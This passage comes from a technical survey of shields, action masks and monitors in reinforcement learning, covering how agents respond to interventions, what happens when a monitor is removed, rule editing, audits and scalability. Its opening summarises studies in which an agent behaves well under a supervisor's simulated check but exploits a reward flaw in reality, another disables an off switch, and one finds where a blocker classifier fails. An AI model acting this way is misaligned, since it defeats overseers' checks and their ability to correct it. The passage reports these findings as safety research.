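This function gives the probability that the environment receives action a in state s if the agent's policy is π. Without intervention it equals π(a|s), and with a mask it equals the rescaled probability of a. Because the function takes the whole policy as input, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent continue. The agent's data contain the executed actions.

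Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms. Three of them keep a table of values Q(s, a). After each step they move the value of the executed action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which they estimate in different ways:

- **Q-learning** uses the highest value of any action in the next state.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the environment will receive a different one.
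- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the value of the action that the environment actually receives next.
- **The evolution strategy** keeps no table. It tries out variations of the whole policy and favours those with the highest total reward.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the original MDP, as if there were no interventions, because their estimates don't include the function P_A. Empirical Sarsa accounts for interventions in later steps but not in the current one, and it may have no solution to converge to. The evolution strategy accounts for both current and later interventions. Virtual Sarsa ignores interventions even though it is on-policy, contrary to Leike and colleagues' suggestion that on-policy algorithms adapt to interventions and off-policy ones ignore them.

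In the main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation or in reality, and the environment sends it to the other one 10% of the time. Completing the task properly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Whenever the agent reaches reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation, and if the policy exploits the flaw there, aborts the real task at a cost of 3 points. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result. The last column follows from the rules of the game:

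| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earns more by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in the reward outside it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa score lowest of the four, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the best because they let the supervisor see what is wrong with the reward.

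Ignoring interventions is not always an advantage. In one of the DeepMind gridworlds, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but this makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did the opposite in both environments.

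Designers can choose between the two behaviours through the training data. If they record the action the policy chose instead of the one executed, Q-learning treats the intervention as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the intervention depends on the policy's action in the current state, which is true of an ordinary shield but not of the supervisor with the simulation.

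Recording executed actions also helps when the shield changes. If the robot moved left and ended up in cell 0, that record stays true whatever the shield permits later. But Q-learning's convergence proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which an enforced ban makes impossible. If the value table starts at zero, a banned action's value stays at zero. When every step gives a reward of -1, that zero may be higher than the value of any permitted action, and Q-learning then spreads the overestimate to neighbouring states. Designers can prevent this by using the highest value among permitted actions only in the update.

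All these experiments used tiny environments, and the proofs cover only tabular learners. In Road Runner, the agent found a corner of the screen where the classifier failed, which suggests that deep networks can also find ways around a blocker.

### Taking the shield away

Hamilton and colleagues tested all their agents with the monitor on and off. In one task, a spacecraft had to dock with another without exceeding a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The table shows PPO agents in the two-dimensional version, tested *without* the monitor and averaged over ten training runs:

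| Training | Successful dockings | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 47% | 132 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 68% | 1.1 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 83% | 155 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 89% | 1.2 |

Training with a monitor helped the agents learn to dock, but not to obey the speed limit. When tested without the monitor, agents that had trained with no penalty for its interventions docked in 83% of episodes but broke the limits at about two thirds of all time steps. Adding a penalty of only 0.001 points per intervention during training nearly eliminated the violations.

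The design of the monitor also mattered. The monitor in the table checks the spacecraft's state against a safe region that engineers defined in advance. Another design runs a simulation to check whether a backup controller could still keep the spacecraft safe. Without a penalty, agents trained with that design docked in 92% of episodes with the monitor on and 34% with it off. With a penalty, the figures were 73% and 46%. In the three-dimensional version, agents trained with the penalty did as well without the monitor as with it.

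Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on a monitor, more often with PPO than with SAC, and that the outcome depends heavily on the random seed. The pendulum agents that recorded their chosen actions never became dependent, probably because the pendulum's reward already favours staying upright, far from the limit, while the docking reward favours approaching quickly.

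Dependence on a filter can be much worse when several robots share a space. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found that SAC agents trained behind a collision filter collided in 98% of episodes when run without it. They give two reasons. Action aliasing leads SAC to overrate unsafe actions that the filter corrected during training. The filter also keeps near-collisions out of the data, so the agents get no practice in the states where they most need it.

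The researchers wanted to remove the filter because it needs to know every robot's position and intended action. For 20 robots, it takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 milliseconds per robot for a policy alone. They therefore train the policy to work without it. The policy learns its task only from executed actions, using an algorithm that never estimates the value of an action missing from the data. It also learns to imitate the actions the filter computes for artificial near-collision states, so no robot has to be in danger.

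The resulting policies, which observe only their surroundings, ran without a filter for 1,800 simulated episodes and had no collisions. An earlier method that adds safety terms to the reward had collisions in up to 44% of episodes. However, versions of the new policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound for robots that control their speed directly. If the policy falls short of the filter's condition by at most ν at every step, it enters the safety margin by at most ν/α, where α is a constant of the filter, so small errors don't add up over time.

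This training moves the prohibition into the weights, so enforcement now depends on gradient updates. An engineer who changes the collision rule has to retrain the policy.

Adding a filter to a policy that trained without one can lower its task performance. In *FAITH* (2026), performance fell when PPO did not train through the filter, because the policy had not adapted to the corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy then learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. This fits the theorem on filtered MDPs, which guarantees good performance only with the same filter in place.

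### Faster learning and lost exploration

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were early to measure how much time rules can save. Their method, rule-interposing learning, adds rules to a DQN. Each rule has a condition and a set of recommended actions, such as "if the bird is too low, flap". If the agent picks an action outside the recommended set, the program replaces it with a random recommended one with probability

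$$P_t = p_0\,\gamma^t$$

and stores the executed action in the training data. For safety rules, both p₀ and γ are 1, so the rule always applies. For acceleration rules, γ is 0.8, so the probability drops to about 0.11 after ten steps and 0.01 after twenty. (Zhang and colleagues describe these rules as fading over the course of training, but their pseudocode restarts the count in every episode.)

With acceleration rules, the DQN reached a given reward 20% sooner in Flappy Bird, 8% sooner in a shooting game and 32% sooner in Breakout. After a fixed training time, its reward was 8%, 82% and 108% higher, respectively. In a gridworld with a 600-point penalty for falling into a trap, an agent with a single safety rule never fell in and did much better early in training.

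Zhang and colleagues also observed that some rules became obsolete because the network had learned to follow them. This is plausible for advice like "flap", since the agent experiences the benefits. It's less certain for the trap rule, because the agent never learned what a trap does, and the researchers report no test without the rule. The program also ignores the rule set whenever two rules contradict each other, which leaves the agent unprotected in those cases.

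Other studies had similar results. Huang and Ontañón's masked agents found their first reward after less than 0.1% of training on every map, while agents with penalties needed between 0.4% and 3.4%. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, shielded agents on a grid with lava reached a high reward early, while the unshielded agent eventually got a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers to leave longer gaps between commands. Removing the safety override and its penalty shortened the average gap from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds on Cart-Pole, and by less on two other tasks.

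How much an agent loses by exploring less is harder to measure. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that visits to unsafe states can help an agent generalise, and dynamic shielding lowered the final reward in two of the seven tasks described earlier. Hamilton and colleagues found that monitors that step in only at the last moment produced better agents than filters that correct the course gradually. They think this is because the agents trained with monitors collected more varied data. They also found that SAC, which seeks out untried actions, gained less from a monitor than PPO did. But their SAC agents almost never docked under any conditions, probably because the rewards had been tuned for PPO, so the docking results are weak evidence about exploration.

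Hamilton and colleagues rank training with a penalty and no monitor first overall because it did well most consistently across their experiments, although the monitor with a penalty often did better with PPO. They recommend the monitor with a penalty if training itself has to be safe.

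## Are explicit rules easier to audit than trained weights?

An auditor who inspects an agent with explicit constraints will want to know:

- what the agent may not do
- why a particular action was blocked
- what changed after somebody edited a rule
- whether the written rules match the agent's behaviour

Engineers can't answer any of these questions by reading a neural network's weights. They can test the network, and *SafeAdapt* can certify its top-ranked action in a finite list of states, but engineers have to repeat that work for each new prohibition. Explicit rules make some of the answers much easier to find. They help less when the rule is short but its consequences fill a huge table, or when the rules only summarise what an agent used to do.

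### Editing a rule instead of retraining

Khandelwal and colleagues argue that requirements often change after deployment even though the environment stays the same. They propose a specification G = (Ψ, C, P) that people can edit:

- **Applicability rules (Ψ)** describe when an action makes sense. For example, only dishwasher-safe items belong in the dishwasher. These rules guide the policy but nothing enforces them.
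- **Hard constraints (C)** forbid actions. C(s, a, G) equals 1 if action a is forbidden in state s, and 0 otherwise.
- **Soft preferences (P)** attach a cost to permitted actions, such as noisy ones at night.

If an applicability rule must hold without exception, the designers move it to C. The agent may then choose only from the feasible set A_G(s) in the earlier action-mask formula. The program recomputes this set at every step from the current G, without using the policy's parameters, so an edit to C takes effect at the next step without a gradient update.

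One of their examples is a tool that now requires a supervisor's approval. Suppose an office agent chooses between tool X, tool Y and asking the supervisor. An administrator adds a constraint that forbids tool X unless the state contains an approval. With invented probabilities, the edit works like this:

| | Tool X | Tool Y | Ask the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
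| After the edit, without approval | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| After the edit, with approval | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An auditor can compare the two versions of G and see that they differ in one constraint. She can also search the log for unapproved uses of tool X, and any that occurred after the edit would point to a fault in the enforcement. If the company had fine-tuned the policy instead, she could still search the log to see how often the agent had complied so far. But she would have no edited line to inspect, and the training might also have changed how the agent uses other tools.

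But the auditor can't learn everything about the agent's new behaviour from the edited line. When it lacks approval, the agent uses tool Y more than three times as often as before, which matters if tool Y has its own risks. The agent also learned its task before approval was required, so it may rarely ask for it. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may perform poorly when an edit removes many of its usual actions, and suggest limited fine-tuning to restore performance. The shield would still enforce the constraint, but the auditor would again have to deal with changed weights.

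The edit also assumes that the system already has a field for approvals and an action for requesting them. If either is missing, the edit becomes what Khandelwal and colleagues call a schema-extending edit, which may require some training. The approval field also needs protection, because an agent that can write to it could satisfy the constraint without a supervisor's approval.

Khandelwal and colleagues haven't tested any of this experimentally, but they propose benchmarks to measure how well an agent performs immediately after an edit, how often it violates the constraints, and how quickly a fixed amount of fine-tuning restores its performance. They also leave open whether designers can prove that the feasible set never contains a forbidden action without making the set too restrictive.

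### Norms that arrive after training

Adam and Eiter (2025) test a similar idea in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivating example is a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Retraining the car to follow a new norm would take time, so they keep the old policy and add a planner.

The planner uses answer-set programming (ASP), in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy them. At each step, the planner takes the current state and the policy's ranking of actions and looks for a plan of k actions. It checks candidate plans against every way the environment could respond. It chooses a plan by weighing penalties for broken norms against the policy's preferences, and the agent carries out its first action.

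In Adam and Eiter's Gardener game, an agent has learned to reach a target on a grid as quickly as possible. It kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters. After training, the researchers add the norm that it must not kill. Plants stay still, but frogs move at random, so a plan fully satisfies the norm only if the agent would kill nothing however the frogs move.

They also tested a Pac-Man agent with the new norm that it must not eat ghosts. The table shows averages per game, with a planner that considers only cells within a radius of five around the agent:

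| Task | Policy alone | Planning 1 step ahead | Planning 6 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener without frogs: plants killed | 11.2 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Gardener with frogs: plants killed | 4.00 | 1.90 | 1.02 |
| Gardener with frogs: frogs killed | 2.80 | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| Pac-Man: ghosts eaten | 2.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Pac-Man: games won | 81% | 78% | 88% |

The Gardener results are for 100-by-100 grids, and the Pac-Man results are for the largest maze. Pac-Man's average score fell from 2,581 to 2,212 with the longer plans, which is unsurprising because eating ghosts earns points. In Pac-Man, the planner averaged at most 54 milliseconds per move. In Gardener with frogs, the longer plans took 6.5 seconds per move, after almost a minute of preparation. A radius of three cut the time per move to 1.4 seconds and saved about as many plants and frogs.

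A third experiment concerned a network router that decides which data to keep in its memory. The new norms prohibited keeping news for too long and deleting recent government content. In five simulated scenarios, violations of the news norm fell by 81% to 95%. Violations of the government norm fell to zero in four scenarios, but only from 95 to 88 in the fifth, where the router received more priority content than it could store. The original policy was a standard rule for managing memory, not a trained network.

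Violations rarely fell to zero. Adam and Eiter let the planner break a norm for a penalty, because an agent with strict norms might get stuck. An auditor therefore has to read the penalties as well as the norms. The planner also plans only k steps ahead, so unlike a shield with a winning region, it can't guarantee that the agent won't get trapped later.

Adam and Eiter describe ASP as transparent, but they measured violations, rewards and computing time, not whether people understood the programs. The norm about plants is easy to read because one line adds a penalty whenever the agent and a plant share a cell. The norm about frogs takes many more lines and is encoded indirectly. The solver has to derive a fact that holds only if every possible movement of the frogs is harmless. A reader who knows the norm may still struggle to confirm that this code implements it.

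### A short rule and a long shield

Shields can also be hard to audit. A specification such as "never collide" is easy to read, but the shield is usually a large table that lists the permitted actions for every state. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) point out that this table gives no reasons for its entries, and consider it almost as hard to understand as the neural policy. One of their shields, for a car on a three-lane highway, has 232,216 entries.

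They explain the table with decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the distance to the next car less than 5 metres?" Their method first computes the risk of every action in every state, as for a probabilistic shield with threshold ε. It then assigns each state to one of four categories:

- **Safe:** every action has a risk of at most ε.
- **Critical:** some actions are within the threshold and others exceed it.
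- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds the threshold, but no violation has happened yet.
- **Unsafe:** the agent has already violated the specification.

In the row of five cells, with the original wind and no accepted risk, cell 0 is safe, cells 1 and 2 are critical, cell 3 is dangerous and cell 4 is unsafe.

The explanation has three levels. A Level 1 tree gives the category of any state. For a critical or dangerous state, a Level 2 tree shows which actions the shield permits in that group of states. If someone asks why the shield blocked an action, Level 3 lists the most probable accidents that could follow even if the agent took the safest available action at every later step. The list continues until the accidents' total probability exceeds the threshold.

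For example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. Level 1 classifies the state as critical because of the distance between them. Level 2 shows that the car may only brake because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away. Level 3 shows that keeping the same speed would take the car to position 5, where it would collide within two steps even if it braked.

The Level 1 and Level 2 trees reproduce the shield exactly, so an auditor doesn't have to worry about a gap between the explanation and the table. They are also much smaller:

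| Environment | Entries in the shield | Nodes in one full tree | Nodes in Level 1 | Average nodes in a Level 2 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing aircraft, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

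(For the largest shield, the appendix gives slightly different sizes of just under 70 nodes for Level 1 and an average of 36 for Level 2.)

The trees help most with questions about a single situation. To find out why the car braked, a driver needs only one path through Level 1 and one Level 2 tree, but an auditor checking the whole shield needs all the Level 2 trees. Level 1 is a binary tree with 57 nodes, so it has 29 endpoints. If only 12 of them needed a Level 2 tree of average size, the auditor would have to read about 600 nodes in total. That is more than the single tree has, but still far easier to read than 232,216 table entries.

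The small tree sizes also depend on hand-designed tests, such as one based on the distance that would remain if the car braked now. Rieder and colleagues say that another such test would drastically shrink the trees for the largest shield, but would require more detailed knowledge of the driving task. On randomly generated frozen lakes, the trees stayed small when holes covered 4% of the grid but grew when they covered 20%. Rieder and colleagues measure clarity by the number of nodes and leave a study with human readers for later.

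An explanation can match a shield exactly and still be wrong about which actions are safe on the road. The shield for three lanes and variable speed was set to allow no risk, but the car still crashed a few times during training because the model of the highway was slightly inaccurate. The trees that explain the shield come from the same model, so they would have shown the actions that led to those crashes as safe.

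### Can people tell a good specification from a bad one?

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports an experiment that tested whether people can check a formal specification. The 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, read rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. They had to judge whether the rules would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a gridworld version of capture the flag.

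Participants judged 45% of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Familiarity with formal methods and level of education both had a significant effect. Participants also tended to approve specifications, which made them more accurate on valid ones and less accurate on invalid ones. In a safety audit, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the auditor's job is to catch the invalid ones.

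Siu and colleagues conclude that their data don't support the common belief that people can readily interpret formal specifications when checking a system. They tested only one logic and one game, and better training or presentation might help. Their result also doesn't show that weights are easier to check, because nobody in the study judged a neural network. A formal specification is at least precise enough for a computer to check the agent against it, but a person still has to decide whether the specification forbids the right things.

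### Rules that only describe an agent

Some researchers extract rules from a trained policy to find out what it has learned. Liu tested this approach in September 2026. The table lists the six audit properties mentioned earlier:

| Property | What Liu checked | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | whether the log is unaltered and matches a replay | why the agent acted as it did |
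| Lossless coding | whether software can restore a compressed log exactly | what the policy has learned |
| Rule coverage | how many new situations the extracted rules cover | whether the policy is correct |
| Behavioural agreement | how often separately trained policies choose the same action | whether they share a common core |
| Composition quality | how well a policy built from several agents' rules performs | whether it chooses among the rules in the best way |
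| Value-model reliability | how accurate the estimates of future reward are | whether a policy built on those estimates works |

The experiments used Cart-Pole and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a pendulum with two joints. Liu trained eight agents on each task with different random seeds. The software divided each number in the state into four ranges, which gave 256 possible boxes for Cart-Pole and 4,096 for Acrobot. If an agent had taken the same action at least eight times in a box, and in at least 70% of its visits there, the software recorded the rule "in this box, take this action".

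In tests of trace integrity, the software replayed more than a million recorded steps for each task and got identical results. Each log entry also contained a fingerprint that depended on all earlier entries. When Liu changed one reward in a copy of a Cart-Pole log, the checker rejected the copy at the first step. But these checks can't show that the program's original log was accurate.

To compare two agents' rules, Liu used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of rules they share by the number of different rules they have between them:

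$$J(R_1,R_2)=\frac{|R_1\cap R_2|}{|R_1\cup R_2|}$$

For example, two sets of 100 rules that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or about 0.56. The average over all pairs of Cart-Pole agents was also about 0.56, while the average for Acrobot was only 0.10.

Liu then compared a pair of Cart-Pole agents with an index of 0.58. Both agents had rules for 77 of the same boxes, and their rules recommended the same action in all 77. But on 10,000 new states, the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which is close to chance because there are only two actions. One agent was also much better at the task, balancing the pole for the full 500 steps compared with about 131 for the other.

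The boxes may be too coarse, since two agents can share a most common action in a box and still disagree about most of the states inside it. The rules are also built from actions the agents sampled during training, whereas the finished agents always take their top-ranked action. In Acrobot, where the lowest possible score is −500, a policy assembled from all eight agents' rules scored −443, and its score rose to −142 when Liu rebuilt the rules from top-ranked actions. The same change slightly lowered the score in Cart-Pole, so the sampling probably doesn't explain the disagreement there. The 51.4% also comes from a single pair of agents on a single task.

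The extracted rules *describe* the two agents, but no code made the agents follow them. If a mask had forbidden "push left" in one of the boxes, neither agent could have pushed left there, however much they disagreed elsewhere. The figure of 51.4% is therefore not evidence against enforced rules. It is a warning to auditors who extract rules from a network and then treat them as a specification. (Reading the text rules that a language model writes for itself likewise doesn't show whether the model follows them.)

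Coarse boxes can cause trouble for enforced rules too, as with the robot that confused a hallway with a pond. A prohibition also covers only the forbidden actions, so two agents with the same shield may behave quite differently in everything it permits.

### When extracted rules become enforced rules

Liu also tried enforcing the extracted rules during training. Whenever an agent entered a box for which it had a rule, a mask blocked every action except the one the rule specified. In Cart-Pole, this raised the average score of three agents and lowered that of five. The overall average fell from 327 to 272. When Liu tested the trained networks without the mask, they averaged 225.

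The mask also corrupted the evidence for the rules. The software updated the rules every 50 episodes from the agent's latest actions, many of which the mask had forced. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from the mask. No agent dropped a rule, because the mask prevented the actions that could have contradicted it.

In all eight runs, the network's preferred action matched the rule less often than in unmasked training, and the average fell from 89% to 68%. An auditor who looked only at the executed actions would have missed this, because those actions followed the rule in every box that had one. One network scored 486 by itself but only 96 when its rules overrode it.

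These rules copied the agents' own habits and were unrelated to harm, so their effect on the score is weak evidence about shields. But any rule that an agent learns from data shaped by its own mask would pose the same risk for audits. A rule that people wrote in advance, or that an algorithm computed from a model, doesn't have this problem because its justification doesn't depend on the agent's later behaviour.

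### A clean log and an idle rule

Even a genuine record of compliance may be weak evidence that the rule caused the behaviour. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy a formal specification with probability one for reasons unrelated to the specification. The agent may never meet the situation that the rule covers, the environment may produce the required outcome whatever the agent does, or the ordinary reward may already lead to the same behaviour.

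A common way to test whether a rule influenced training is to weaken it and train the agent again. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* proves that this test can show no effect even when the training mechanism matters, and proposes a corrected version. An auditor can test an enforced rule without retraining the agent, by deleting the rule in a simulator and watching the frozen policy.

She can also ask for a log of both the actions the policy proposed and those it carried out, like the count of attempted catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues kept in Pong. Suppose the office agent has never used tool X without approval since the edit. If the log shows 400 blocked attempts, the constraint is preventing violations, and removing it would be dangerous. If it shows none, the agent may have learned to ask first, or it may not have had a task that needed tool X.

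## How large and how uncertain an environment can a shield cover?

The largest shield that Rieder and colleagues explained has 232,216 entries, for a car on a three-lane highway. A shield for a busy street or a warehouse full of people would need far more entries. Designers may also be unsure what an action will lead to or which state the agent is in. The state description may leave out a hazard, or the sensors may fail to detect it. A faster computer can process a larger shield, but it can't correct a wrong model or make a camera recognise a pedestrian.

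### How states multiply

Solving the safety game takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, which sounds cheap. But a state is a combination of features, and every yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations. With n such features there are 2ⁿ states. The table assumes a computer that processes ten million states per second:

| Yes-or-no features | States | Computing time |
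|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | about 1 billion | under 2 minutes |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 31 hours |
| 50 | about 1 quadrillion | 3.6 years |

The speed is invented, but it matters little. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more features in the same time.

Designers therefore drop every feature that is irrelevant to safety from the shield's model, though the policy can still use those features. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone that must not hit a building. Its shield can ignore the temperature and the destination. Dropping ten of 40 yes-or-no features reduces the number of states from about a trillion to about a billion. With the smaller model, engineers can sometimes compute a shield for an environment in which they could never compute the best policy.

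But someone has to judge which features are irrelevant. If the drone must also land before its battery runs out, temperature may matter, because cold weather drains batteries.

### Where the "billions of states" come from

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* claims that current methods can handle billions of states, citing only *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), the published version of their 2018 work on Pac-Man and warehouse robots. If anything, "billions" is too low. The 2018 version puts the full model of a classic Pac-Man maze at about 10⁵⁰ states and the part relevant to safety at about 10¹² (a trillion). However, Jansen and colleagues never solved a model with a trillion states in one piece.

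Most of the reduction comes from ignoring the dots that Pac-Man eats. Each dot is either still there or gone, which affects the score but not whether a ghost catches him. Dropping the dots shrinks the model by a factor of about 10³⁸, as much as dropping 126 yes-or-no features.

Two further simplifications break up the remaining trillion states:

- **A short horizon.** The shield considers only the next ten steps and treats each decision separately. Ghosts too far away to reach Pac-Man in that time drop out of the calculation.
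- **One ghost at a time.** The software computes the risk from each ghost separately and then combines the results.

This leaves many models with about a million states each. For the largest maze, the software made 269,426 such calculations, which took about five and a half hours on one processor core.

The results below come from 300 training episodes per maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
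|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

An episode ends when Pac-Man has eaten every dot or a ghost has caught him. In the largest maze, the shielded agent scored far more points than the unshielded one, but a ghost still caught it in practically every episode. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep several ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

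Treating each ghost separately may also contribute. Suppose Pac-Man stands in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. He could escape the left ghost by running right and the right ghost by running left, so each risk is low by itself. The combined estimate is then low too, although he can't run both ways. (The agents were also very simple, with a learning algorithm that used only three features of the game. A better agent might win more often behind the same shield.)

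In the warehouse, Jansen and colleagues saved computing time by shielding a forklift only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic is heaviest. With eight shielded crossings, the share of successful episodes rose from 16% to 71%, and the other 29% ended in a collision. Shielding more crossings made little difference.

The environment does have billions of states, as claimed, but the guarantee covers only the risk over the next ten steps. It also assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current move.

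### Five moves ahead in Atari games

An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of memory. That is 1,024 yes-or-no features, or about 10³⁰⁸ possible combinations, so nobody can compute a table for all of them. The rules are also buried in each game's code, where designers can't easily turn them into a model. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, avoid both problems by running the game itself a few steps ahead. Their shield follows these steps before every move:

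1. It simulates the agent's own preferred moves for H steps. If nothing unsafe happens, the agent carries out the first move.
2. Otherwise the shield rewinds the game and tries other sequences. It picks the action the agent likes best among those that begin a safe sequence.
3. If no sequence is safe, the agent carries out its original choice.

With n actions, there are up to nᴴ sequences of H steps. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so looking five steps ahead can mean checking 1.9 million sequences, and looking ten steps ahead can mean checking 3.6 trillion. The shield usually checks far fewer, because the agent's own plan is safe most of the time.

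To test the shield, Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. They call some of these shallow, meaning that the agent can still avoid a violation ten or fewer frames before it would happen. In the shooting game Assault, for example, the player must not overheat the gun, which it can always prevent by not firing. Others are very demanding, such as never losing a life or, in Bowling, getting a strike with every throw.

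They first tested seven trained agents without a shield, from 30 starting positions per game. Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property had no violations. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties, including the one about the gun. High scores and safety were correlated, but no agent was safe in half of its runs.

Two of the agents then played with a shield that looked five steps ahead. Without any retraining, both satisfied all the shallow properties, but in every run one still violated 26 of the 43 properties and the other violated 21. These figures don't support Giacobbe and colleagues' conclusion that the shield improves safety across all games. In Bowling, the ball leaves the player's hand hundreds of frames before it misses every pin, so a five-step shield can't prevent the miss.

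The shield's guarantee also covers only H steps. Suppose a car needs eight steps to stop and is heading for a cliff. A five-step shield finds no danger until the cliff is five steps away, and by then the car can't stop in time. Because no safe sequence exists, step 3 returns control to the policy, which may even accelerate. A shield with a winning region would have made the car brake earlier.

The method also needs an exact simulator that it can copy and rewind at any moment, which is available for Atari games but not for a warehouse.

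### Running the shield only where the policy is unproven

A shield can also be too slow. Looking up a table entry takes almost no time, but if the inputs are continuous, such as distances, the shield may have to solve a set of logical constraints at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the added computing time in Particle World, where an agent moves across a plane to a target without hitting obstacles. Episodes with a shield took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as episodes without one, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

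The shield was necessary. Corsi and colleagues had trained more than 250 agents and chosen the best five, none of which collided in 100 random trials. They then used a verifier, a program that checks a neural network's output for every possible input in a given range. For each of the five agents, it found inputs that would lead to a collision.

Their solution is to find out in advance where the policy is safe and run the shield everywhere else:

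1. A program divides the input space into boxes and uses random samples to estimate which boxes are safe.
2. The verifier checks every box that seems safe. If it finds a single unsafe input, the box counts as unsafe.
3. Another program merges the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World, into fewer and larger regions. Some safe inputs end up in these regions, which costs time but not safety.
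4. When the agent runs, the system turns on the shield only if the current input lies in an unsafe region.

Corsi and colleagues also tested the method on Mapless Navigation, in which a robot finds its way through an unknown arena with local sensors. The table shows the range across five agents per task. Computing times are relative to the same agent without a shield:

| Task | Time with shield always on | Share of steps with shield on | Time with the new method |
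|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 29% to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1% to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

In Particle World, the verifier took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent on a computing cluster. In Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier to save time. The "safe" boxes there depend on random samples alone, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

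This method reduces the computing resources a shield needs to run, but it doesn't let the shield cover larger environments. Designers still need a model and a specification, and now they also need a network small enough for the verifier to handle.

They also give up an attraction of shields that Alshiekh and colleagues stress, that a shield doesn't depend on the details of the learning algorithm. The map of safe boxes is valid only for one set of weights, so a single gradient update can make it wrong. Editing the rules also requires a new map.

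### When the agent can't tell which state it is in

An ordinary shield needs the exact state. In many environments, the agent gets only partial information about the state, such as a camera image that could come from several places. Researchers model this as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which is an MDP that also specifies the probability of each observation in each state.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes a shield that uses the belief support, the set of all states the agent could be in. After every action, the program replaces each state in the set with all its possible successors, then removes those that don't fit the new observation. The shield permits an action only if the agent can stay safe from every state in the resulting set.

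The program must be given the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. If the agent can guarantee its safety when it is probably in cell 1 but possibly in cell 2, it can also do so when the odds are reversed. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) notes that the winning region doesn't depend on the transition probabilities or the rewards.

Suppose the robot in the row of five cells has no position sensor. It starts in cell 0, and the original wind can push it one cell to the right when it is in cell 0, 1 or 2.

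| What the robot has done | Where it could be | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0 | left, stay, right |
| stayed once | 0 or 1 | left, stay |
| stayed twice | 0, 1 or 2 | left |
| then moved left | 0, 1 or 2 | left |

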